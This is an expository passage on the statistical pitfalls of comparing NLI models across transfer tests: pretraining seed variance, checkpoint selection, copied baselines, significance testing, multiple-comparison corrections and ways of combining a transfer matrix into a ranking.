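The 100 copies of BERT with similar MultiNLI scores and very different HANS scores all started from the same pretrained model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) instead pretrained 25 copies of BERT-base from scratch, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on MultiNLI. The table shows how often two of these models gave the same label to the same sentence pair.

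| Test | Same pretrained copy | Different pretrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, correct label "not entailment" | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the pretraining seed reduced agreement by 3.5 points on MultiNLI and by 6.4 points on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. Accuracy on those HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Most researchers who compare BERT with another design have only one released copy of each, so they can't tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from the design or from the pretraining seed.

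Scores also differ between laboratories. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, note that published HANS scores for BERT-base ran from 50.0% to 62.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so depending on the paper, BERT appears to have learned either nothing useful for HANS from MultiNLI or a fair amount.

Their own experiments widened the range. They fine-tuned the same models with two sets of training code, one from the popular Transformers library and one they wrote themselves. Each score is an average over 3 to 16 runs.

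| Model | MultiNLI, library code | HANS, library code | MultiNLI, own code | HANS, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.7% | 54.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| ALBERT-base | 83.1% | 66.6% | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| BERT-large | 85.9% | 72.0% | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.5% | 73.1% | 87.5% | 77.7% |

ALBERT-base (a variant of BERT with far fewer parameters) beat BERT-base on HANS by 12.6 points with the library code, but by only 0.2 points with the other code. A paper that used only the library code might credit ALBERT's design with better generalisation. The problem would be hard to see from the MultiNLI scores, since BERT-base gained only 0.3 points there from the change of code.

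Bhargava and colleagues used the same optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters) and similar learning rates in both versions, and did not isolate what caused the difference. Training length is one possible cause, because they found that longer fine-tuning improved HANS accuracy while barely changing the larger models' MultiNLI scores.

The spread between runs indicates how many runs a comparison needs. With their own code, the standard deviation of the HANS scores was 4 points for BERT-base and 2.2 for ALBERT-base. If a researcher trained one copy of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores would be √(4² + 2.2²), or about 4.6 points. Roughly one such comparison in three would show a larger gap than that, in either direction, although the models' average scores are almost equal. With five runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference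 between their average scores would fall to about 2 points.

More fine-tuning runs do not control for chance differences in pretraining. RoBERTa-base generalised more consistently than the much larger BERT-large. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may be inherently better, or that the pretrained copy of RoBERTa they tested may happen to be better than their copy of BERT.

### Choosing which version of a model to test

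A network changes throughout training, and researchers have to decide which saved version, or checkpoint, to test. They also choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. They normally pick whatever scores best on a validation set, so a transfer score depends on where that validation set comes from:

- With validation data from the training corpus, the score estimates what users will get if they have no labelled data from the new corpus.
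- With validation data from the target corpus, it estimates what the model can do for users who have such data and use it only for choosing. They could also have trained on it, so this is a less natural situation.
- With a pooled set from several target corpora, it measures how well one version can serve all of them. It no longer tests how the model copes with a corpus that nobody anticipated.

An invented example shows how the choice can reverse a result.

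| Checkpoint | In-domain accuracy | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, early | 88% | 60% |
| Model A, late | 90% | 54% |
| Model B, early | 87% | 56% |
| Model B, late | 89% | 57% |

Selecting checkpoints by in-domain validation accuracy picks the late checkpoint for both models, and Model B then beats Model A on the target dataset, 57% to 54%. Selecting them by validation accuracy on the target dataset instead picks A's early checkpoint and still picks B's late one, so Model A wins, 60% to 57%.

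Real models can behave like Model A. When Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the MultiNLI pairs that were hard for it, it did well on both MultiNLI and HANS after using about a quarter of the corpus. After training on a further 13% of the corpus, it lost its accuracy on HANS.

Zhang and colleagues stopped training each network when it did best on a pooled validation set, drawn from the same 14 sources as their transfer tests. This probably explains why many of their SNLI scores are lower than the published ones, although implementation differences may also contribute. The last column of the table replaces their SNLI score with the published one.

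| Model | SNLI, published | SNLI, Zhang and colleagues | Average of 14 test sets | Source drop | Source drop from published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 77.6% | 72.7% | 49.0% | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| InferSent | 84.5% | 83.7% | 52.7% | 31.0 | 31.8 |
| DecompAtt | 86.3% | 83.1% | 54.2% | 28.9 | 32.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 87.5% | 56.0% | 31.5 | 32.0 |

DecompAtt, which compares the two sentences word by word, seems to lose 2.1 points less than InferSent, which turns each sentence into a separate vector, but it loses 0.3 points more when the published scores are used. Zhang and colleagues concluded that word-by-word models have slightly smaller drops than the stronger sentence-vector models. That advantage averages 1.0 point with their SNLI scores and 0.4 with the published ones, so more than half of it may come from when they stopped training.

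The last column still understates the drop for users without target data, because a checkpoint chosen on SNLI would probably have scored higher on SNLI and lower on transfer.

Stacey and colleagues used no outside data to choose their settings. In comparing their gains with earlier ones, they listed separately the methods that other researchers had tuned on outside data. This is good practice, but the gains are still hard to compare because the starting models differ so much. The largest gain on MultiNLI's matched section, 1.4 points, came from a method tuned on outside data and applied to an LSTM, which reached only 47.2%. The best of their own methods gained 1.2 points and reached 88.1%.

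Researchers can also choose training settings without validation data. Gupta and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model, chose the one with the lowest training loss (a measure of error on the training data) after 1,000 steps, and then trained for three passes through the data. This prevents any model from gaining an unfair advantage through tuning on the target dataset, though it may favour learning rates that reduce loss quickly over those that give better final results.

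Using identical settings for every model is not necessarily fair either, and a better standard is to put equal effort into tuning each one. Aluguvelly trained ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (355 million) on the same mixture of ordinary and informal text. RoBERTa scored 33.8%, no better than guessing, until he added a warm-up period in which the learning rate rises gradually. ELECTRA did not need one. With identical settings, ELECTRA would have beaten RoBERTa by more than 50 points on SNLI, but with the warm-up RoBERTa was ahead.

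### Data, size and prompts

What researchers need to hold equal depends on the conclusion they want to draw. Someone choosing a system to use can compare a large language model fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs with an encoder trained on 550,000, as Stacey and colleagues did, because both are real options. But that comparison can't show which design is better, since the models also differ in size, pretraining and amount of SNLI training data.

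Training corpora of different sizes cause a similar problem. Hosseini and colleagues compared T5 models trained on about 671,000 pairs from GNLI, their generated dataset, with T5 models trained on MultiNLI, which has about 393,000. On the eleven outside datasets about factual consistency, T5 small averaged 72.1 after training on GNLI and 63.5 after training on MultiNLI. Cutting GNLI to the size of MultiNLI gave very similar accuracy to the full GNLI set, so the extra data does not explain GNLI's advantage.

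The comparison between GNLI and WANLI does not control for training set size. T5 small averaged 65.2 when trained on WANLI, which has about 103,000 training pairs. In the GNLI experiments, models usually needed at least 300,000 GNLI pairs to do well, so some of GNLI's lead may come from its size.

When corpora differ in size, equal training time can mean either equal passes through the data or equal training steps. Three passes through MultiNLI in batches of 32 pairs take about 36,800 steps, while three passes through WANLI take about 9,600. With equal steps, training would repeat each WANLI pair nearly four times as often as each MultiNLI pair. Either choice is reasonable, but readers need to know which one the researchers made.

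Model size can reverse the ranking of two training corpora. The table gives average scores on the same eleven datasets, where guessing would score 50.

| Model | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| T5 small | 63.5 | 51.8 |
| T5 large | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| T5 XXL | 82.8 | 83.0 |

An experiment with T5 small alone would suggest that ANLI is almost useless as training data. With T5 large, ANLI is the better corpus by 3.6 points, and with T5 XXL the two corpora perform equally well. Any claim about which corpus transfers better should therefore specify the model or, preferably, cover several model sizes.

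Parameter counts alone are a poor way to match models. In the experiments by Bhargava and colleagues, ALBERT-base, with 11 million parameters, scored 69.2% on HANS, while BERT-medium, with 42 million, scored 52%. ALBERT reuses parameters across several layers, so its count understates how much computation it does.

Models also differ in how much pretraining they received and on what data. Sellam and colleagues found that doubling the number of pretraining steps raised BERT's MultiNLI accuracy by 0.7 points, as much as some papers report for a new method. A model whose pretraining included labelled MultiNLI pairs has a larger advantage on that corpus, and adjusting the fine-tuning data cannot remove it.

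A prompted model's accuracy depends partly on the prompt. DeBERTa-base scored 84.7% on MultiNLI's matched section after Stacey and colleagues trained it on SNLI. GPT-4o-mini ties with it when given their prompt but scores about 2 points lower with Aluguvelly's. The required answer format matters too. If a model replies with something other than one of the labels, researchers can count the reply as wrong, discard the pair or ask again, and each rule can give a different accuracy.

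### Two scores for the same baseline

Researchers often save time and money by copying a baseline score from an earlier paper. This is risky even when the model and the corpus have the same names. For example, two teams trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI and reported in-domain accuracies 8 points apart.

| | Hosseini and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy on WANLI | 86.5% | 78.3% |
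| Learning rates tried | 3 | 6 |
| Basis for choosing settings | MultiNLI validation set | Training loss after 1,000 steps |
| Length of training | 15,000 steps (about 4.7 passes) | Three passes (about 9,600 steps) |
| Training runs | Not stated | Apparently one |

Sampling error cannot explain the difference. If both teams used WANLI's 5,000 test pairs, the 95% margin on each score is about 1 point. Longer training probably doesn't explain it either, because T5 large scored 92.1% in the study by Hosseini and colleagues after 10,000 steps, about as many as Gupta and colleagues used for the larger model. The learning rate or an unlucky run could have lowered the 78.3% score.

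The higher score may be less reliable. T5 large beat T5 XXL, and the WANLI scores also changed unexpectedly with extra training data. When Hosseini and colleagues added GNLI to the WANLI training data, T5 small rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on the WANLI test, and T5 large reached 96.8%. Training T5 small on GNLI alone gave only 56.6%. Adding GNLI to MultiNLI or ANLI never raised the in-domain score by more than about 0.2 points. Overlap between WANLI's training and test pairs is one possible explanation, but neither paper provides evidence of it.

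The published details are not enough to determine which score is right. Training the model with each recipe and scoring both versions on the same test file could resolve the question.

The choice between the two scores can reverse a conclusion. Measured from 78.3%, the WANLI model that Gupta and colleagues trained lost 2.1 points on edited SNLI pairs and 4.2 on hard ones, against 9.2 and 6.6 for the best models trained on older corpora. Starting from 86.5%, the WANLI model's drops would be 10.3 and 12.4 points, and it would look less robust on both tests. (This is only an illustration, since a model with 86.5% accuracy on WANLI would probably also have different scores on the other tests.)

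The lower reference score would also shrink T5 XXL's target gap from MultiNLI to WANLI, from 20.5 points to 12.4.

### Sampling error when two models take the same test

Even with perfectly matched training, a test set is only a sample of the pairs its makers could have collected. The approximate 95% margin for an accuracy *p* on *n* independent pairs is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 60% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 3.0 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

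The formula can also be used to check published margins. Aluguvelly reports 95% margins of 0.3 to 0.5 points for accuracies between 62% and 93% on about 9,800 pairs. The formula gives 0.5 to 1.0 points, so his figures look more like standard errors, which are about half as large. His main comparisons use a separate test, so this probably does not change his conclusions.

The formula gives too small a margin when test pairs come in groups. SNLI usually has three hypotheses for each caption, and a model that misreads the caption may get all three wrong. The problem is worse in HANS. Its 30,000 pairs would give a margin of at most 0.6 points, but they come from only 30 templates, and a model often gets nearly all the pairs from one template right or nearly all of them wrong. That margin is reasonable for new sentences from the same templates, but far too small for new kinds of sentence.

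Suppose Model A gets 600 of 1,000 pairs right and Model B gets 630. If they had been tested on separate sets of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.3 points, so a 3-point lead would be weak evidence that Model B is better. Since both were tested on the same pairs, comparing their results pair by pair can give a more precise estimate of the difference.

McNemar's test ignores the pairs that both models got right or both got wrong, because those reveal nothing about which model is better. Let *b* be the number of pairs that only Model B got right and *c* the number that only Model A got right. If the models were equally accurate, *b* and *c* should be about the same. The test statistic, with a small correction for working with whole numbers, is

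(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The same two accuracies can give different answers:

| | Only B right | Only A right | Statistic | p-value | Margin on B's 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that mostly agree | 90 | 60 | 5.6 | 0.018 | 2.4 points |
| Models that often disagree | 190 | 160 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 3.7 points |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally accurate. B's lead is probably real in the first row but could easily be chance in the second. A reader can't tell which row applies from the two accuracies alone.

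The result of McNemar's test is often obvious. Aluguvelly's combination of training on informal text and converting emoji back into words corrected 1,027 of ELECTRA's errors on the emoji version of SNLI. The accuracies imply that it introduced about 237 new errors, which gives a test statistic of about 490.

The researcher can also answer the same question by simulation, using the bootstrap, which also works for measures such as F1 or an average over several corpora. The researcher draws 1,000 pairs at random from the 1,000 test pairs, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the models on that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the margin. The researcher must score both models on the same sample each time to keep the advantage of a shared test. If the pairs are grouped by caption or template, the researcher should draw whole groups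 instead of single pairs.

McNemar's test compares two trained models, not the architectures and training procedures that produced them. Two BERT models that differ only in their random seeds could show a highly significant difference on HANS. That result would be correct, since one model is better than the other, but it would not be evidence about BERT's design.

Sellam and colleagues propose comparing training recipes with the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both the seeds and the test pairs. If both recipes start from the same pretrained copies, as when one adds an extra training stage, each resample uses the same copies for both. Otherwise, the researcher resamples seeds separately for each recipe.

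They used this method with five pretraining seeds to test whether doubling the pretraining steps helped BERT. MultiNLI accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, with a p-value below 0.001. RTE accuracy rose by more, from 64.4% to 65.5%, but with a p-value of 0.14. RTE's validation set has only about 280 pairs, so a gain of 1.1 points means about three more pairs classified correctly.

Ignoring either source of chance can make a result look more certain than it is. In another experiment, Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender stereotypes in a coreference system, using 25 pretraining seeds for each and a test covering 60 occupations. Redrawing only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053. Redrawing both gave 0.13, so the apparent improvement was no longer significant.

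### Correcting for many cells

A transfer matrix allows many comparisons. Aluguvelly compared four ways of preparing a model on five versions of the test. Comparing each of the six pairs of methods on every version takes 30 significance tests. If none of the methods differed and the significance tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

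The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which with 30 tests gives 0.05 / 30, or about 0.0017. This keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%, but it can miss real differences. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / *m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the second with 0.05 / (*m* − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that one and all later ones as not significant.

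Suppose Models A and B are two architectures, each trained on three corpora, which gives six transfers to compare. The 3-point lead from the earlier example, with a p-value of 0.018, comes from one of them.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | Both methods |
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | Both methods |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | Holm only |
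| 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | Neither |
| 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | Neither |
| 0.60 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | Neither |

Four transfers would count as significant without a correction, three with Holm and two with Bonferroni. The 3-point lead is not significant under either correction, but it would have been if the researchers had planned to test only that transfer. They should therefore decide which cells to compare before seeing the results, and report every comparison they made.

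### The minimum a reader needs to see

To check a comparison between two models, a reader needs:

- The accuracy in every cell, with the number of test pairs, the number of labels and the share of the most common label.
- The exact pretrained version of each model, its training data, the length of training and, for a prompted model, the full prompt and the rule for reading answers.
- The data used to choose checkpoints, settings and prompts, and the number of options tried for each model.
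- The number of runs and the spread between them, with pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds reported separately.
- A note of which baselines the researchers trained themselves and which they copied.
- Each model's answer to each test pair, for every run.

Summary tables cannot replace the last item. For five runs of two models on 1,000 pairs, it is a file of 10,000 predicted labels. With that file, a reader can run McNemar's test or the bootstrap, merge the labels differently, or leave out disputed pairs. In the example of the two models that mostly agree, comparing their predictions pair by pair would reduce the margin of error on the 3-point lead from 4.3 points to 2.4.

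## Turning a matrix into a verdict

Even when every score in a table is fair, one model often scores higher in some columns and another model in others. Anyone who wants to name the better model has to combine the columns, and the choice of method can change which model ranks higher.

### One table and two winners

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* contains a good example. Besides the experiment with 32 SNLI examples, the researchers trained the same seven models (four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo 2) on 128 examples. The seven outside test sets include WNLI, which tests whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to, and PAWS, which has sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The researchers removed neutral pairs and list 50% as the score for guessing. The table shows four of the seven models, with scores averaged over three training runs.

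| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B | OPT 13B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 98.0% | 95.3% | 80.4% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% | 82.0% | 61.4% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 54.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 55.8% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% | 49.9% | 54.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% | 53.4% | 57.3% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% | 51.8% | 52.3% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% | 48.6% | 54.8% |

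The next table summarises the outside scores in six ways. The mean ranks come from ranking all seven models on each test, with 1 for the best.

| Summary | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B | OPT 13B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of MultiNLI, SciTail and RTE | 77.8% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 57.3% |
| Mean of all seven | 63.9% | 70.2% | 60.2% | 55.9% |
| Mean of all seven, minus 50 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 5.9 |
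| Mean rank | 2.9 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Wins against the model of similar size | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 49.7% | 60.7% | 48.6% | 52.3% |

A researcher who cared about ordinary corpora might average over MultiNLI, SciTail and RTE, which favours OPT 30B by 5.9 points. Averaging over all seven datasets favours OLMo 2 32B by 6.3 points. Both choices are easy to defend, and neither involves any error in the scores.

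About 90% of OPT's lead on the three ordinary corpora comes from SciTail. Of the 35 ways to choose three of the seven test sets, OPT 30B wins on only five, all of which include SciTail. Adding WNLI to the three ordinary corpora puts OLMo 2 ahead, 72.4% to 71.4%. The winner also depends on the amount of training data. With 64 SNLI examples instead of 128, OPT 30B leads over all seven datasets, 63.7% to 62.3%.

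### What the mean assumes

A plain mean gives a point on one test the same weight as a point on any other. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, doubted that this makes sense for unrelated datasets. He also objected that an excellent score on one dataset can make up for poor scores on the others. He surveyed conference papers from 1999 to 2003 and found that at most 10% of the relevant ones in any year reported such averages. He made an exception for sets of related problems, an exception that arguably covers NLI corpora.

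The mean also weights each kind of test by the number of columns it occupies. HANS and PAWS both penalise models that rely on shared words, so the average over all seven datasets counts this weakness twice.

Subtracting the chance score from each column takes the same amount off every model, so it cannot change which model scores highest. It does make the size of a lead easier to judge. OLMo 2 32B's mean of 70.2% is only a tenth higher than OPT 30B's 63.9%, but its margin over chance is about 45% larger.

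Rescaling can change the winner. This means dividing each margin over chance by the largest margin possible:

(accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

Suppose Model A scores 70% on a two-label test and 60% on a three-label test, while Model B scores 65% and 66%. B has the higher plain mean, 65.5% to 65%. After rescaling, A scores 0.40 on both tests and B scores 0.30 and 0.49, so A has the higher mean, 0.400 to 0.395. The ranking changes because rescaling makes a point on the two-label test count a third more than a point on the three-label test.

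Chance can also be the wrong baseline. SciTail has no contradictions, so the researchers presumably kept its neutral pairs. Its most common label covers about 60% of the pairs in the standard test set, so OLMo 2 32B's 60.7% may be no better than giving that label every time.

### Ranks, wins and the worst case

Mean ranks avoid the problem of comparing points across tests, because they use only the order of the models on each one. Demšar recommends testing them with the Friedman test, which measures whether the mean ranks differ more than they would if all the models were equally good. With *N* test sets, *k* models and mean ranks *R*, the statistic is

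12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × (sum of *R*² − *k*(*k* + 1)² / 4)

For the seven models it comes to 1.5 × (122.2 − 112), or 15.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.02, so at least some of the models probably differ. The formula is only approximate with fewer than about ten test sets. To find out which models differ, Demšar suggests the Nemenyi test, which requires a gap of 3.4 between two mean ranks in a table of this size. Only one of the 21 pairs, OLMo 2 32B and OPT 13B, has a gap that large. The mean ranks of the two largest models differ by just 1.1.

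Ranks discard the size of each difference. OPT 13B beats OLMo 2 13B by 10 to 21 points on MultiNLI, SciTail and RTE, and loses by at most 6 points on the other four datasets. OPT's average is 4.3 points higher, yet its mean rank is slightly worse. It trails by half a point on ANLI, where both models score near chance, but the ranking counts this as a full loss.

A mean rank also depends on which other models are in the table. The smallest OPT, with 2.7 billion parameters, has a better mean rank than OLMo 2 13B, 4.7 to 5.0. But OLMo 2 13B beats it on four of the seven tests, so the order would reverse if the table contained only these two. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, give an example in which algorithms A and B each win by 30 points on ten of 20 datasets, so they are exactly tied. When three other algorithms are added to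 the comparison, the difference between A and B becomes significant on the mean-rank test. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two models being compared.

One such test is the sign test, which counts wins. By Demšar's table of critical values, a model must win all seven columns for significance at the 5% level. OLMo 2 32B beats OPT 30B on only five, including RTE, where it leads by 0.2 points. Demšar argues that counting only the wins that are significant on their own, as some researchers do, makes the comparison less reliable. If one algorithm beat another on all of 1,000 datasets, luck would be a very poor explanation, even if every margin were insignificant.

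The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes some account of the size of the differences. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the differences that favor each model. OLMo 2 32B gets 21 and OPT 30B gets 7. The smaller sum would have to be 2 or less for the result to be significant, and the p-value is about 0.30. If we treat the seven datasets as a sample of all the tests someone might have chosen, the evidence that OLMo 2 32B is better in general is weak. This doesn't contradict its large leads on WNLI and PAWS, since a model can be clearly better on particular tests without being better on most.

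The lowest score is the natural summary for someone who doesn't know what text a model will be used on and wants to avoid a disaster. Researchers use it in other fields too. For example, on FMoW-WILDS, a satellite image dataset, they score models on the region of the world where accuracy is lowest. By this measure OPT 30B does badly, because it is no better than guessing on PAWS. But the measure is reliable only if every test is fair, since a single test with bad labels can decide the result. The lowest score also can't rise as researchers add tests, so a model tested on three datasets will tend to look safer than one tested on ten.

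*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports several summaries of its results. The benchmark takes models trained on eight GLUE tasks and tests them on outside data. Models trained on MultiNLI, for example, are tested on SNLI and SICK. ELECTRA-large came first by mean score, mean rank and smallest percentage drop. BART-large came fourth by mean score but sixth by percentage drop, so at least two models with lower mean scores appeared more robust by that measure.

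### Accuracy on the line

If outside accuracy always rose with in-domain accuracy, the in-domain score would rank the models correctly and nobody would need to combine columns. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found something close to this in image recognition. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's outside accuracy against its in-domain accuracy.

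The points fell close to a straight line once both axes were rescaled with the probit function. Probit turns an accuracy into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. For eight of the ten listed pairs of datasets, the line accounted for more than 97% of the variation in outside accuracy.

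Accuracy on outside datasets was usually lower than in-domain accuracy, but by a predictable amount. Training for longer, changing the settings or using more data from the same source moved a model along the line relating the two accuracies, but not above it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved a model above the line, though in several cases pretrained models stayed on it.

The pattern also did not hold on some datasets. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue samples from different hospitals, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added one kind of random noise to ordinary photos, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation.

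Their experiments did not include text. Yang and colleagues report a linear relationship for most of their language tasks. In NLI, the 100 copies of BERT with nearly equal MultiNLI scores but very different HANS scores are a clear exception.

### Scoring a model by its height above the line

Where a line does exist, researchers can use it to judge a model by how much better it does than its in-domain accuracy predicts. They call this height *effective robustness*:

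effective robustness = outside accuracy − outside accuracy predicted from the in-domain score

Suppose models with 85% in-domain accuracy typically score 60% on another corpus, and models with 90% score 66%. Model A scores 90% in-domain and 68% on the other corpus, 2 points above the typical score for its in-domain accuracy. Model B scores 85% and 65%, which is 5 points above. B is more robust in this sense, and the cause of its robustness may be worth studying. A is still the better choice for someone who needs correct answers on the second corpus.

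This measure is fairer than the source drop because it allows for the accuracy that a typical model loses in transfer. But it depends on which models define the line, and it has no clear meaning where there is no line.

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) applied it to NLI. They trained models on samples of different sizes from MultiNLI or SNLI so they could compare two kinds of model at the same in-domain accuracy. For outside tests, they used HANS, the medical corpus MedNLI, and whichever of MultiNLI and SNLI the model had not been trained on.

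Larger versions of BERT needed fewer examples to reach a given in-domain accuracy, but at that accuracy they did about as well on outside data as smaller ones. Their better transfer was therefore in line with their higher in-domain accuracy. Pretraining RoBERTa on more text, by contrast, raised average outside accuracy at a given in-domain accuracy. Fine-tuning BERT with a prompt that describes the task did too, but the advantage disappeared at around 1,000 training examples.

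These are averages over the outside tests, so a single height above the line may not describe each test. For instance, fine-tuning with a prompt on MultiNLI brought no gain in robustness on SNLI.

### When better in-domain means worse elsewhere

The relationship can also run backwards. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, trace this to cues that work in the training corpus but mislead elsewhere. ("ID" means in-domain.)

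They returned to Camelyon17 with ten pretrained networks. For each, they retrained the last layer with ten seeds and saved it after each of ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, in-domain accuracy rose slightly and out-of-domain accuracy fell as training continued. This trend became obvious when they added 24,000 classifiers trained to differ from one another. They also tested five other datasets and found inverse relationships of varying strength in four.

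Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of which models they plotted. When Teney's group kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, the points formed a vertical band and the falling trends were no longer visible. Researchers who keep only the checkpoint with the best in-domain score also discard the models that would reveal a trade-off.

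Their clearest NLI example comes from *Generalized but not Robust?*, in which Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on SNLI in five ways. They report ten scores on data from outside SNLI: four from a set of diagnostic examples, three from a "stress test" with distractions and spelling noise, and three from HANS. The last two columns of the table average the HANS scores and the other seven separately.

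| Training | SNLI | All ten scores | Three HANS scores | Other seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6% | 61.7% | 46.1% | 68.4% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 87.8% | 63.3% | 50.8% | 68.7% |
| SNLI and slightly altered copies | 87.2% | 63.1% | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| Debiasing (Learned-Mixin+H) | 81.8% | 63.4% | 51.2% | 68.6% |
| The hardest 10% of SNLI | 62.6% | 65.8% | 59.6% | 68.4% |

The method with the lowest SNLI accuracy has the highest outside average, and the one with the highest SNLI accuracy has the lowest. This inverse pattern, which Teney and colleagues describe as holding across three benchmarks, comes entirely from HANS. On the other seven scores, the five methods are within 0.3 points of each other, although their SNLI scores differ by 27 points. If HANS counted as one column instead of three, the gain from filtering SNLI would fall from 4.0 points to 1.6.

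Both kinds of relationship therefore occur in NLI, since replacing older networks with BERT raised accuracy on SNLI and on most other corpora.

### Whether good results on one outside test predict another

A single summary score would be safer if a model that did well on one outside test usually did well on the rest. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* tests a version of this idea. But stronger models tend to do better on everything, so scores on two outside tests can increase together just because both rise with in-domain accuracy.

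The researchers removed this effect in three steps. They saved several checkpoints during a fine-tuning run and tested each one on the in-domain set and on all seven outside sets. For each outside test *d*, they then fitted a curve *f* that predicts the outside score from the in-domain score at checkpoint *t*, and calculated how far the real score was from the prediction:

residual(*d*, *t*) = outside score(*d*, *t*) − *f*(in-domain score(*t*))

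Finally, they calculated the correlation between the residuals for two outside tests. This is a partial correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for a third quantity. It is positive if checkpoints that do unexpectedly well on one test also do so on the other.

An invented run with four checkpoints shows why the correction matters.

| In-domain score | RTE: predicted | RTE: actual | Residual | HANS: predicted | HANS: actual | Residual |
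|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 58% | +2 | 51% | 50% | −1 |
| 80% | 61% | 59% | −2 | 53% | 54% | +1 |
| 85% | 64% | 65% | +1 | 55% | 54% | −1 |
| 90% | 66% | 65% | −1 | 56% | 57% | +1 |

The actual scores on RTE and HANS have a correlation of 0.76, because both improve during training. The residuals have a correlation of −0.95, so when this model does better than expected on RTE, it usually does worse than expected on HANS.

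The researchers calculated these correlations for all seven models, trained on either SNLI or MultiNLI, and combined three runs for each. They found no stable pattern. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The correlations did not grow stronger with model size or differ clearly between the two training corpora. Replacing the flexible curves with straight lines made little difference. The researchers concluded that a fair evaluation needs several outside tests.

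That advice is sound, but part of the instability may be noise. In the SNLI experiments with 128 examples, every OPT model scored within 3 points of guessing on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. When a model guesses, its residuals are mostly random, so their correlations will be positive for some models and negative for others, whatever the tests have in common. Only six of the 21 pairs of outside tests exclude all three datasets. The models were also trained on only 32 to 128 examples, so the results are weak evidence about models fine-tuned on a whole corpus.

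Partial correlations within a run also leave out differences between models. The seven models rank in almost exactly the same order on HANS and ANLI, and in fairly similar orders on MultiNLI and RTE. But the MultiNLI and WNLI rankings disagree more often than they agree, because the OPT models do better on MultiNLI and the OLMo 2 models do better on WNLI. The outside tests seem to fall into two loose groups, which is why adding or dropping a few columns changes the winner.

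### Concurrence between benchmarks

Researchers often care less about one trained model than about the method that produced it. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced *concurrence* to measure whether two benchmarks rank methods alike. They train each method on the first benchmark's training set and score it on the same benchmark's test set, then do the same with the second benchmark. Concurrence is the correlation between the two lists of scores:

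concurrence = correlation of A(1, 1) and A(2, 2) across methods

Concurrence uses only in-domain scores. It compares two diagonal cells of the transfer matrix across many methods, while transfer accuracy is an off-diagonal cell for one trained model.

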